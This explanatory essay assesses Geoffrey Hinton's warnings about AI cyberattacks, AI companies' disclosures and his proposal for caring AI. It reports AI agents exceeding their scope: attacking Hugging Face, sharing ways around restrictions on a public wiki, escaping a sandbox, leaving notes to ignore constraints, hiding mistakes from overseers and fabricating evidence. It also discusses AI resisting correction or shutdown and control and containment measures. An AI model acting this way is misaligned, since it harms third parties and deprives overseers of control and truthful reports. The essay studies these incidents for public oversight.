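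OpenAI says the volunteers and companies that maintain Linux are moving quickly to repair the flaws. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that the company rated as high severity, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. For now, OpenAI offers the model only to approved customers because it rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical", up from "High" for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. The agents in July did not stay within scope.

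Hinton's slogan leaves out the fact that a repair, once installed, permanently stops attacks that rely on the flaw it fixes. If software had a fixed number of flaws and defenders found them first, AI could end up helping defenders more than attackers.

But this may not happen soon. A repair protects only the machines that have installed it, and some organisations take months to install one. The number of flaws found also depends heavily on the model. A stronger model built more than five times as many working attacks, so a still stronger one may well find other flaws. And the Linux flaws let somebody who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. Repairing them makes an attack harder to complete, but doesn't stop a fake recruiter from gaining that limited access.

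AI can also give defenders false confidence. Coinkite, a Canadian company that makes devices for storing bitcoin, used AI tools to review its software. The tools missed a serious flaw in how two components interacted, and attackers stole over $100 million, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). The people who wrote and checked the software had presumably missed the flaw too, so the theft is a reason to combine AI review with other checks rather than abandon it.

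So far, the gains have been measured by counting flaws found and repaired. Nobody has shown that these repairs have reduced the number of successful attacks. That reduction would be a much better measure, but it is harder to determine because attacks that never happen leave no record.

### How far the prediction has come true

Four months after Hinton spoke, the evidence supports a weaker version of his prediction. Models have become much better at carrying out cyberattacks, and at least one very nasty attack has happened, but there isn't good evidence that AI has made such attacks more common.

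The evidence is weakest for AI systems that attack without instructions. Every test break-in with a public date happened before 5 August, though companies disclosed some of them later. These break-ins support Hinton's worry but can't confirm his prediction. People are certainly using AI to help with attacks, but they were already doing so in 2025. In the Binance theft, attackers used the victim's own AI, but this is a single case, and they may not have needed the tool.

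Hinton may still be right. Four months is a short time, and the attack on Binance took five months to prepare. The strongest models are still mostly behind filters or restricted to approved users. If attacks do increase, they will probably do so after comparable models become widely available.

A fair test of the prediction would count serious attacks, such as those that cost a victim more than $10 million or interrupt an essential service for at least a day. For each attack, investigators would record whether an AI system acted without instructions, people used AI to attack, or attackers hijacked the victim's AI. They would also judge whether the attack would have been much harder without AI. The test could compare the 12 months from 5 August 2026 with the 12 months before, using the same definitions and equally thorough searches for both years.

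The threshold should be low enough to include a reasonable number of attacks, because small counts vary a lot by chance. If the underlying rate is steady and six attacks happen over the two years, at least four will fall in the second year 34% of the time, so a doubling from two to four would be very weak evidence of a real increase. With 30 attacks, at least 20 will fall in the second year only about 5% of the time, so a doubling from 10 to 20 would be fairly good evidence.

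The count should include serious attacks in which AI played no known part. Nearly all attackers will probably soon use AI for something, much as they use search engines, so the number of "AI-assisted" attacks will rise even if the overall danger does not. If the total stays flat while AI's share grows, AI is mostly replacing older methods. Hinton's prediction would look right if the total also rose sharply and investigators found that most of the additional attacks would have been impractical without AI.

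## Whether AI companies can be believed about the danger

Any count of AI cyberattacks would depend heavily on what AI companies choose to report, and Hinton thinks they have a reason to play down the danger. Egan quotes him as saying at Ai4 that "companies investing in AI have a vested interest in telling you two things": that AI won't go rogue and that it won't cause mass unemployment.

This charge is about motive, so it is a good reason to check companies' claims but doesn't show that they are false. Suppose half of all models are safe, and companies call all of those safe, along with 90% of the unsafe ones. Out of 200 models, they would call 190 safe, but only 100 of those (53%) would be. People would learn almost nothing from these reassurances, since they already knew that half of all models were safe. If outside inspectors exposed 80% of the false reassurances, 118 reassurances would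 remain, and about 85% of them would be true.

The companies in this example never call a safe model dangerous, so people could fully trust any admission of danger. Whether people can trust real companies' admissions as much depends on whether those companies can also gain by making their models sound dangerous, as some critics believe.

### Slow and partial disclosure

Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, saying the company was still investigating, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. The following week, Hugging Face published a detailed account of the attack. Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasts that account with OpenAI's seven bullet points.

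The contrast is a bit unfair to OpenAI. Hugging Face only had to explain what had happened on its own servers, whereas OpenAI had to work out what hundreds of its agents had been doing and why. It published a 37-page report four weeks later. But as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the report left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, as well as the messages between agents that its staff had shown at the Black Hat conference.

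OpenAI's silence about its agents' use of public wikis is much stronger evidence for Hinton. The agents had used a German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*. The activity peaked in mid-June and died out on 22 June. OpenAI did not mention it in its August report, or in a reply to members of Congress on 31 August, although Mowshowitz thinks one of their questions clearly covered it. Outside researchers made it public on 4 September.

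OpenAI had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Mowshowitz argues that the company knew even before the attack on Hugging Face, citing, among other evidence, a visit to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the activity stopped. The visit is suggestive, but the addresses don't show who was looking or how much they understood.

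Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the wiki messages, doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because publicity would probably have forced OpenAI's leaders to find out what the agents were doing.

The omission also made it easier to blame the July attack on the hacking instructions, because the wiki agents had been given no such instructions. OpenAI later admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Google said nothing about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked, and Meta's first statement was very brief.

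A company's interest can also affect how it applies its own rules. OpenAI's framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to require extra precautions. For hacking, the highest threshold involves finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in July met that description. Such vagueness lets a company reach the answer that suits it without anyone lying. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the model had "outsmarted its creators", escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He argued that if such an event doesn't cross the threshold, the threshold is hard to take seriously.

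### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI did let outsiders examine the attack. On 29 July it agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, whose three investigators were originally to have two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, making six days in all. Wijk and colleagues set out the terms in their report:

- **Period:** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of that period.
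- **Questions:** They could answer seven agreed questions, including one that OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were any good.
- **Access:** They received about 1,300 records and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
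- **Publication:** OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and they reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. One of those concerned how OpenAI had trained the unreleased model.
- **Money:** They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, worth roughly $400,000.

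The last arrangement was awkward because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned this reliance on AI could weaken the investigation.

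OpenAI's reason for choosing those dates is harder to judge. The period began four days after the wiki activity ended, so the investigation did not cover it. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI excluded it deliberately. But agents also took administrator control of OpenAI's package server on 26 June, which gave OpenAI an innocent reason to start there. OpenAI had less excuse for failing to mention in its own report, published the same day as the investigators', that something similar had happened earlier on the public internet.

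Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" during the last visit, when they got much more complete data. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they might well have published a misleading account.

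The investigators nevertheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and described the OpenAI researchers they met as forthcoming. OpenAI also let them publish conclusions that differed somewhat from its own, which suggests that it did not use its right to redact to control the story. But nothing had obliged OpenAI to bring them in, and Cotra, another of the three, said on the day the report came out that the public should not have to rely on companies to do so voluntarily.

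### What companies have admitted

Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies, which counts against Hinton's charge. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that no US rule required OpenAI to publish so much about the attack. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings. Anthropic also disclosed its break-ins voluntarily and later published a less flattering explanation of them.

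The six cases OpenAI reported in September under its new disclosure framework are even harder to reconcile with a policy of saying that AI won't go rogue. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them. In training, an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model left notes for its future self 27 times, telling it to ignore its normal constraints. In one, it wrote that it should "feel no obligation to be subservient" to the user. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes about hiding mistakes from the people overseeing it, including "Be transparent only if asked."

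In two other cases, models made up evidence. One failed to find earnings figures for a Californian county, even after using exposed login details without permission, so it invented the figures. The other solved a problem by itself but had no web page to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. In the remaining two cases, agents passed information to each other in ways OpenAI had not intended.

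A company that only wanted to reassure people would not have published these reports. But OpenAI promised the framework after outsiders had exposed the wiki incident, and it can still decide what to leave out. The reports are therefore good evidence that the incidents they describe happened, but they do little to rule out worse ones.

Some companies have also slowed down their own work. According to Ruiz in *Did OpenAI lose control?*, OpenAI stopped part of its training after the July attack and again in September, after agents got out of a sandbox and probed government websites. A pause hurts a company more than a statement does, since competitors can use the time to catch up.

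### The pacing statements

In July, staff at AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Employees don't speak for their employers, but by the end of November the heads of two leading companies were also calling for limits.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

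These are real commitments, but their effect on the danger may be small. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is presumably this small in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The delay is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than of how much safer the world will be.

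On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal, which The Next Web covered in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

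This requires no sacrifice from OpenAI until other companies agree. It also depends on a good measure of ability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, so the disagreement was about the method.

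By December, the public message from both Anthropic and OpenAI was roughly that AI could go rogue, but that responsible companies can manage the risk. Hinton's argument applies to that message too, since a company that wants to keep building AI has an obvious interest in people believing that it can do so safely. He does recognise differences between companies. Kennedy reports that Hinton is pleased that Anthropic warns about its own technology.

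### Whether danger sells

Contrary to Hinton, some people suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. One social media user told Platformer that the story of the Hugging Face attack was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Andrew Ng's version of this argument at Ai4 was more careful, because the benefit he described was regulation that holds back competitors.

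Platformer called the marketing theory ridiculous, and an attack that OpenAI took days to notice would attract few customers. OpenAI may still have turned an unwanted incident to its advantage, so ruling out a stunt doesn't settle whether companies benefit from sounding dangerous.

The record fits better with danger being bad for business than with it being good advertising. Companies that saw danger as advertising would hurry to publicise incidents, emphasise what their models could do and leave out their own mistakes. If it were bad for business, incidents would tend to come out late, often through other people, with mild explanations. OpenAI kept quiet about the wikis, and Google about Gemini. Anthropic's first explanation of its break-ins was more favourable to its models than the evidence later justified. OpenAI's August report also admitted to missed warnings, which don't make a model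 sound impressive.

Outside evaluators who get access can also test whether companies exaggerate the danger. If companies do, evaluators should repeatedly find the models less worrying than advertised. In November, METR instead found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up. One case can't show a general pattern, but Hinton would expect this kind of error.

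The suspicion of marketing is stronger as a criticism of how companies present incidents. Constellation Research asked whether Anthropic's July account was partly an advertisement, since it stressed that Claude had not tried to escape and that the newest model had stopped itself. Its analyst Esteban Kolsky thought Anthropic was comparing itself with OpenAI. The suspicion seems more justified now, because the newest model's restraint turned out to be mostly luck. But the account flattered Anthropic by claiming that its model was safer, which fits Hinton's charge at least as well.

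A company's admission of a particular failure deserves more weight than its general warnings about AI. Amodei has warned for years that AI could help people make biological weapons or even wipe out humanity, yet Anthropic still attracted new stock market investors, who, Kennedy remarks, can't say he didn't warn them. A general warning can make a company sound important and responsible, while an admission that its own agents broke into somebody's computers invites lawsuits and investigations. By the same reasoning, a company's claim that its own safeguards worked deserves the most scepticism.

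### Jobs

The second half of Hinton's charge describes what companies say less accurately. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that within one to five years, half of all junior office jobs could disappear because of AI, and unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. The upper figure was nearly five times the US rate at the time. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that whole classes of jobs would disappear, though he expected the world to get rich fast enough to consider new policies in response.

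Jensen Huang has been much more reassuring. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, including the forecast about jobs. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he argued that building data centres would create plenty of work for electricians, plumbers and construction workers. That is true, but it doesn't address the worry about office jobs, because the people who lost them would probably not move into construction.

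Huang fits Hinton's description well, since Nvidia sells the chips that go into those data centres. Amodei's incentives are mixed, which makes him a less clear exception than he seems. Mass unemployment would be terrible publicity and could lead to taxes or restrictions. But a product that can do half of all entry-level office work is extremely valuable to employers, so predicting job losses also promotes the product and can attract investors, even if it frightens workers.

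None of these statements is good evidence about what will happen to employment. Companies know more than outsiders about what their next models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly employers will adopt them or what new jobs will appear. Employment figures are public, so people can check this half of the charge without access to a company's records. They would need those records to check how a model behaved in training.

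### Evaluators inside the companies

The main improvement since August is that outside evaluators now work inside two of the leading companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station at banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

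OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements solve some of the problems with the August investigation. Evaluators who are already there don't have to negotiate access during a crisis or learn how the company works in six days. They may also notice things that nobody would think to ask about, such as a message board. But the comparison with bank examiners is generous, because examiners have legal powers and banks can't refuse to admit them. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted evaluators voluntarily, and OpenAI still has a say in what its evaluators examine.

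A company's right to redact can also matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

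That may be a good reason, but readers can't judge it without seeing the evidence. They have to trust METR, which is still better than trusting Anthropic alone. METR was able to publish its conclusion, reveal that much of the evidence was missing and criticise the company's risk report. In the example of the 200 models, this kind of inspection would expose at least some of the false reassurances, even if the public never saw why they were false.

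### Legal pressure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand documents without a company's consent. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency was also demanding testimony, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

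The FTC is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. This is relevant to Hinton's charge because a false reassurance about safety could count as deception. If companies expect to be penalized for such statements, they have less reason to make them. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

But the FTC's inquiry may not tell the public much. Documents companies give investigators often stay confidential, and the agency may take years to reach a conclusion. The inquiry could also make companies more reluctant to volunteer information, since anything they publish might be used against them. A law requiring companies to report incidents would reduce that problem, because they could no longer protect themselves by saying nothing.

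Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that the United States had no such law when the wiki incident became public. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that lawmakers should expand existing laws to cover incidents like these. OpenAI's voluntary framework appears to be the main new commitment to disclose since August.

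The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether the law made OpenAI speak up before the researchers did.

European rules also focus mainly on incidents that have done damage. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that agents filling up a wiki don't clearly fit either category. A better rule would also cover near misses, as aviation authorities' reporting systems do. The wiki messages did little damage, but they showed, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI's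 agents were working together to get around their restrictions.

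## Hinton's remedy: AI that cares about people

Better reporting and inspection would help people supervise AI systems, but Hinton doubts that supervision will be enough once the systems are much smarter than their supervisors. His remedy is to make AI care about people more than it cares about itself. Developers would have to do this while they still have control, because a system that had taken over might not let anyone change its goals. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told *The Guardian* in October 2026, as Constantin reported.

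### The maternal instincts speech

Hinton presented an early version of the idea at Ai4 on 12 August 2025. According to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton criticised technology companies for trying to keep people "dominant" over "submissive" AI systems. He thought systems much smarter than people would find ways around this and might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy.

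He then said the only case we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. A baby can't outwit or force its mother, but its crying gets her out of bed because instinct and social pressure push her to look after it. Hinton therefore wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

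Hinton returned to the idea again at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, telling *The Telegraph* that unless developers make AI systems really care about people, "we're toast" (EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026)). He also believes that AI already has subjective experience, which many scientists dispute (Fabbretti's *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (2026)). His remedy doesn't depend on this belief, because a system that reliably put people's welfare first would protect them whether or not it felt anything.

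### How far the analogy holds

Hinton's example of babies is better than it first looks, although it is not really the only one. Patients direct doctors who know far more than they do, and company owners direct cleverer employees. But these arrangements rely on courts, professional bodies and competitors, made up of people about as intelligent as the doctor or the employee. Nothing comparable would exist for a system much smarter than everybody.

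The bigger problem is that maternal care took millions of years to evolve. Mothers who neglected their infants left fewer descendants, which selected for a strong attachment with complex biology behind it. Developers have months to train a model, and their training signal rewards what the model does. Their one advantage over evolution is that they can choose what to select for.

Selection also continues after training, since people and companies decide which systems to copy, repair or replace. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), this selection can favour AI that benefits people if AI systems sometimes fail and depend on people to restore them, and people prefer to restore the well-behaved ones. If the systems become able to maintain themselves, this selection weakens, and good behaviour can erode even if training established it. An AI's instinct to care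 for people might therefore need continued reward from them, unlike a mother's instinct to care for her baby.

A mother also usually puts her own child ahead of strangers, so it matters whom an AI would treat as its child. If it cared mainly about its users or the company that made it, everybody else could be in danger. Helpfulness towards the wrong group made the behaviour of OpenAI's agents worse. One reason they gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was a general inclination to help their "peers".

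Some mothers neglect or harm their children. Humanity survives this because each of them affects only a few people. But millions of copies of one AI model could share a flaw, and even one very powerful system might cause a catastrophe. In 2025, Hinton claimed only that "most" caring superintelligent systems would want to keep their maternal instinct.

Hinton's reason for expecting AI systems to keep caring about people is fairly good. Suppose a system that cares about people could delete that concern from its own code. It would foresee that its future self might then let people die, and it doesn't want that, so it would leave the code alone. By the same reasoning, an agent with almost any goal might resist being switched off, but here the goal is one people like.

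But by the same argument, a system with a slightly wrong idea of human welfare would resist correction. The argument also doesn't cover accidental change, such as later training that gradually weakens the system's concern for people. In Tenerife, Hinton himself questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to rewrite its own code.

### Whether people would still be in charge

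People have control only if their decision counts even when the system disagrees. Hinton's proposal is mainly a way to secure people's welfare after they lose that control. A caring parent overrules a child who wants to play in the road. Similarly, if people voted to switch off a caring superintelligence, and it expected thousands to die as a result, its concern for them would be a reason to refuse. A baby mostly influences when it gets fed and held, and has no say in where the family lives, though Hinton calls its position control.

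Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton's proposal in 2025, telling CNN that it was "the wrong way to frame it". She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give these up or choose to do so. This is a strong objection to wanting an AI mother, but a weaker reply to Hinton, who thinks people will lose control anyway and that the realistic alternative is worse. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. To answer him, Li would have to show that people can either keep control of much smarter systems or avoid building them.

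Even a kind AI that never overruled anyone could leave people worse off by doing too much for them. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the worry that people who rely on AI for everything will become passive and lose the ability to run their own lives. The comparison with a baby is misleading here, because good parents gradually hand over decisions until the child no longer needs them, while people would stay less intelligent than the AI. The paper also warns that care is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations too.

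Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI who now runs the AI alignment company Softmax, suggested at the 2025 conference that people should build collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. Collaboration sounds more dignified than being looked after, but it is most stable when each side has something the other needs, and it is unclear what a superintelligent system would continue to need from people.

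### LeCun's built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, welcomed Hinton's speech as a simplified version of his own approach, "objective-driven AI", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. Developers would hardwire a system so that it could act only to complete objectives people gave it, subject to guardrails. The two most important would be submission to humans and empathy. LeCun would also add simpler guardrails, according to The Decoder, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

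LeCun and Hinton still disagree about submission, which Hinton had said would not work. People can correct a mistake in a system's empathy if it has to obey them, but not if it cares about them without obeying. LeCun's version is therefore safer as long as the system submits, but Hinton doubts that a system much smarter than its designers will keep submitting.

Specifying empathy is difficult too. LeCun has suggested that a built-in drive could make a system feel "good" when it perceives joy in nearby people. A system with only that drive might prefer drugging people to solving their problems, or learn to fool its own sensors. The essay *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises his proposal.

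At Ai4 in 2026, Ben Goertzel called the models behind the break-ins "amoral", not evil. He thought the incidents showed the importance of instilling morals in AI and making it care about humanity, which is similar to Hinton's remedy. Many of OpenAI's agents knew their attack was unauthorised and carried on, which strengthens this conclusion.

### Attempts to define and train care

In November 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether work on his proposal had begun. "Not really," he said, calling it "one of the great hopes". A few researchers had in fact started on something similar before his speech. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) defines kindness as a motive to maximise the rewards of everyone a model knows about. At each step, the model should choose the action that maximises

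Σᵢ E[R₀ⁱ + γR₁ⁱ + γ²R₂ⁱ + …],

where Rₖⁱ is how rewarding person *i* finds what happens *k* steps from now, E is the model's expectation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The model can't observe these rewards directly, so it has to estimate what other people want.

A companion proposal, *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024), answers the worry about an overbearing parent by assuming that people's reward functions already include their desire for freedom. This helps, but because the rewards are added together, other gains can outweigh a loss of freedom. If taking away a person's choice lowers their reward by 5 units but improves their health by 8, the proposal counts taking it away as kind.

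The 2024 definition paper also describes an earlier approach by Franzmeyer and colleagues, in which altruism means keeping as many future situations as possible open to another person. This protects freedom better but barely accounts for welfare, since a person can have many options and be miserable in most of them.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) is the most direct attempt to follow up Hinton's speech, but it reverses the roles. The AI is first a child, and a "mother" network teaches it to care about third parties and then leaves. The child network operates in a very small simulated world. It has its own task, which Balogh compares to a video game, and people sometimes ask it for water. It has two steps to serve each request.

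Sometimes the water is poisoned. When this happens with two steps left, the only acceptable action is to replace the water first. The child must not hand over the poisoned water, and if it carries on with its own task, it will have too little time to help safely. The child therefore has to learn what an action will make possible later, as well as whether it does harm immediately.

It learns a score between 0 and 1 for how acceptable each action is to the people affected. If at least one available action scores 0.5 or more, a veto removes those that score less. The child then picks the remaining action it values most.

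Balogh proves that the veto holds no matter how much the child comes to value its own task, given a correct model of the world and protection against tampering. Some softer rules fail, such as multiplying value by score. Suppose, in a simplified one-step version, that helping is worth 3 to the child and has a score of 1, while ignoring the request has a score of 0.2. Under that rule, the child would ignore the person once its own task was worth more than 15, because 0.2 × 15 = 3.

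In another result relevant to the summer's incidents, Balogh shows that a learner whose objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes its designers label as harmful. So if a model is rewarded only for capturing flags, training can't teach it to avoid harming strangers. To teach that, the training has to take other people's welfare into account.

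The definitions can also differ on what caring requires. Suppose one action scores 1.0 for one person and 0.3 for another, while a second action scores 0.6 for both. Adding the scores, as the kindness definition does with rewards, favours the first action (1.3 against 1.2). Balogh's rule uses the lowest score, so it permits only the second. Parents often make such choices between their children, but an AI's designers would have to choose a rule in advance or let the system work one out.

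In Balogh's experiments, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But the water-request world has only 27 kinds of situation, and Balogh offers no guarantee outside the worlds he defined. He also did not test a child more capable than its mother, and he has no general result on whether a child would choose to keep its veto, which is the hardest part of Hinton's proposal. A veto that the child can't remove is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother's instinct.

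### What current training can show

Hinton and Christiano regard training on human ratings as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", according to Field. A model that cares about people and one that has learned to sound caring can both get high ratings. They behave differently only when harming somebody would help with a task and the model thinks nobody is checking.

Anthropic has tried to train its models for difficult situations like this. A copy of Claude Mythos 5 that got more training on accepting failure showed less biased reasoning on a new test than the released model. This is good evidence that training can improve conduct, but it doesn't show that the copy cares about the people it might have harmed. The copy could have learned only that giving up is sometimes rewarded.

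For many purposes only an AI's conduct matters, but that includes its conduct in situations it hasn't met before. Hinton wants AI to care about people because genuine concern should carry over to those situations better than a habit would. Recognising harm doesn't guarantee such concern. When AISI asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually recognised that its attack would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway.

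Testing alone can't easily close this gap. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would fail 3,000 times in a million real tasks. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is doubtful for models that often identify situations as possible tests. Better tools for reading a model's internal activity might eventually help, but current ones still produce false results.

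### The containment letter

Hinton doesn't rely on care alone. On 13 October 2026, he and Yoshua Bengio were among about 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed an open letter calling for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models capable of cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) and The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) describe what the signatories want:

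- **Isolation:** developers and testers should at first keep such models off outside networks, if necessary by physically disconnecting their machines from the internet.
- **Oversight:** independent bodies should supervise this, since the signatories don't think voluntary commitments are enough.
- **Reporting:** organisations should report every security incident in which containment fails to the international body, which would keep a register and eventually make it public.
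- **Research:** scientists should do more work on AI safety and containment technology.

The signatories expect that, without immediate changes, future incidents will be "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told Nichols that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and security (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

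Hinton's call for better containment is consistent with his view that people can't contain AI much smarter than themselves. The letter recommends isolation "in the short term", and good engineering can still contain present models. Containment would give researchers time to work out how to make AI care about people. The register might help them more directly, because real incidents show how models treat strangers in situations nobody has staged.

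LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. If he is right, containment standards would still make sense, though perhaps a new international body would not. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thought the AI Act was already enough to deal with rogue AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested an international "technology stability board" with similar functions.

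Getting governments to cooperate may be the hardest part. Until two days before the letter came out, the Trump administration was blocking US companies from giving Britain's AISI early access to their models. An international body would need that kind of access all the time, including from rival countries.

In an interview on 6 October, Hinton also supported an approval process for advanced AI roughly like the one for new drugs, in which companies would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. He does not expect AI development to stop, and he does not think people should refuse to use AI, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. He had earlier joined more than 850 public figures in urging a slowdown of work on superintelligence specifically (Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*).

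Drug-style approval would put the burden of proof on the companies, but it depends on measurable results, such as the number of heart attacks in a drug trial. There is no agreed test for whether an AI cares about people, so for now a regulator would have to settle for evidence of good conduct and secure containment.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November, AI leaders argued about whether people should ever give superintelligent AI the kind of authority a mother has. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to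 letting self-driving cars take over once statistics show they are safer.

The comparison with self-driving cars is fairly good for narrow decisions but poor for running a society. A passenger still chooses the destination, and people can judge the car's safety from millions of trips. They would have no such record for an AI government, and might be unable to remove one that went wrong.

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

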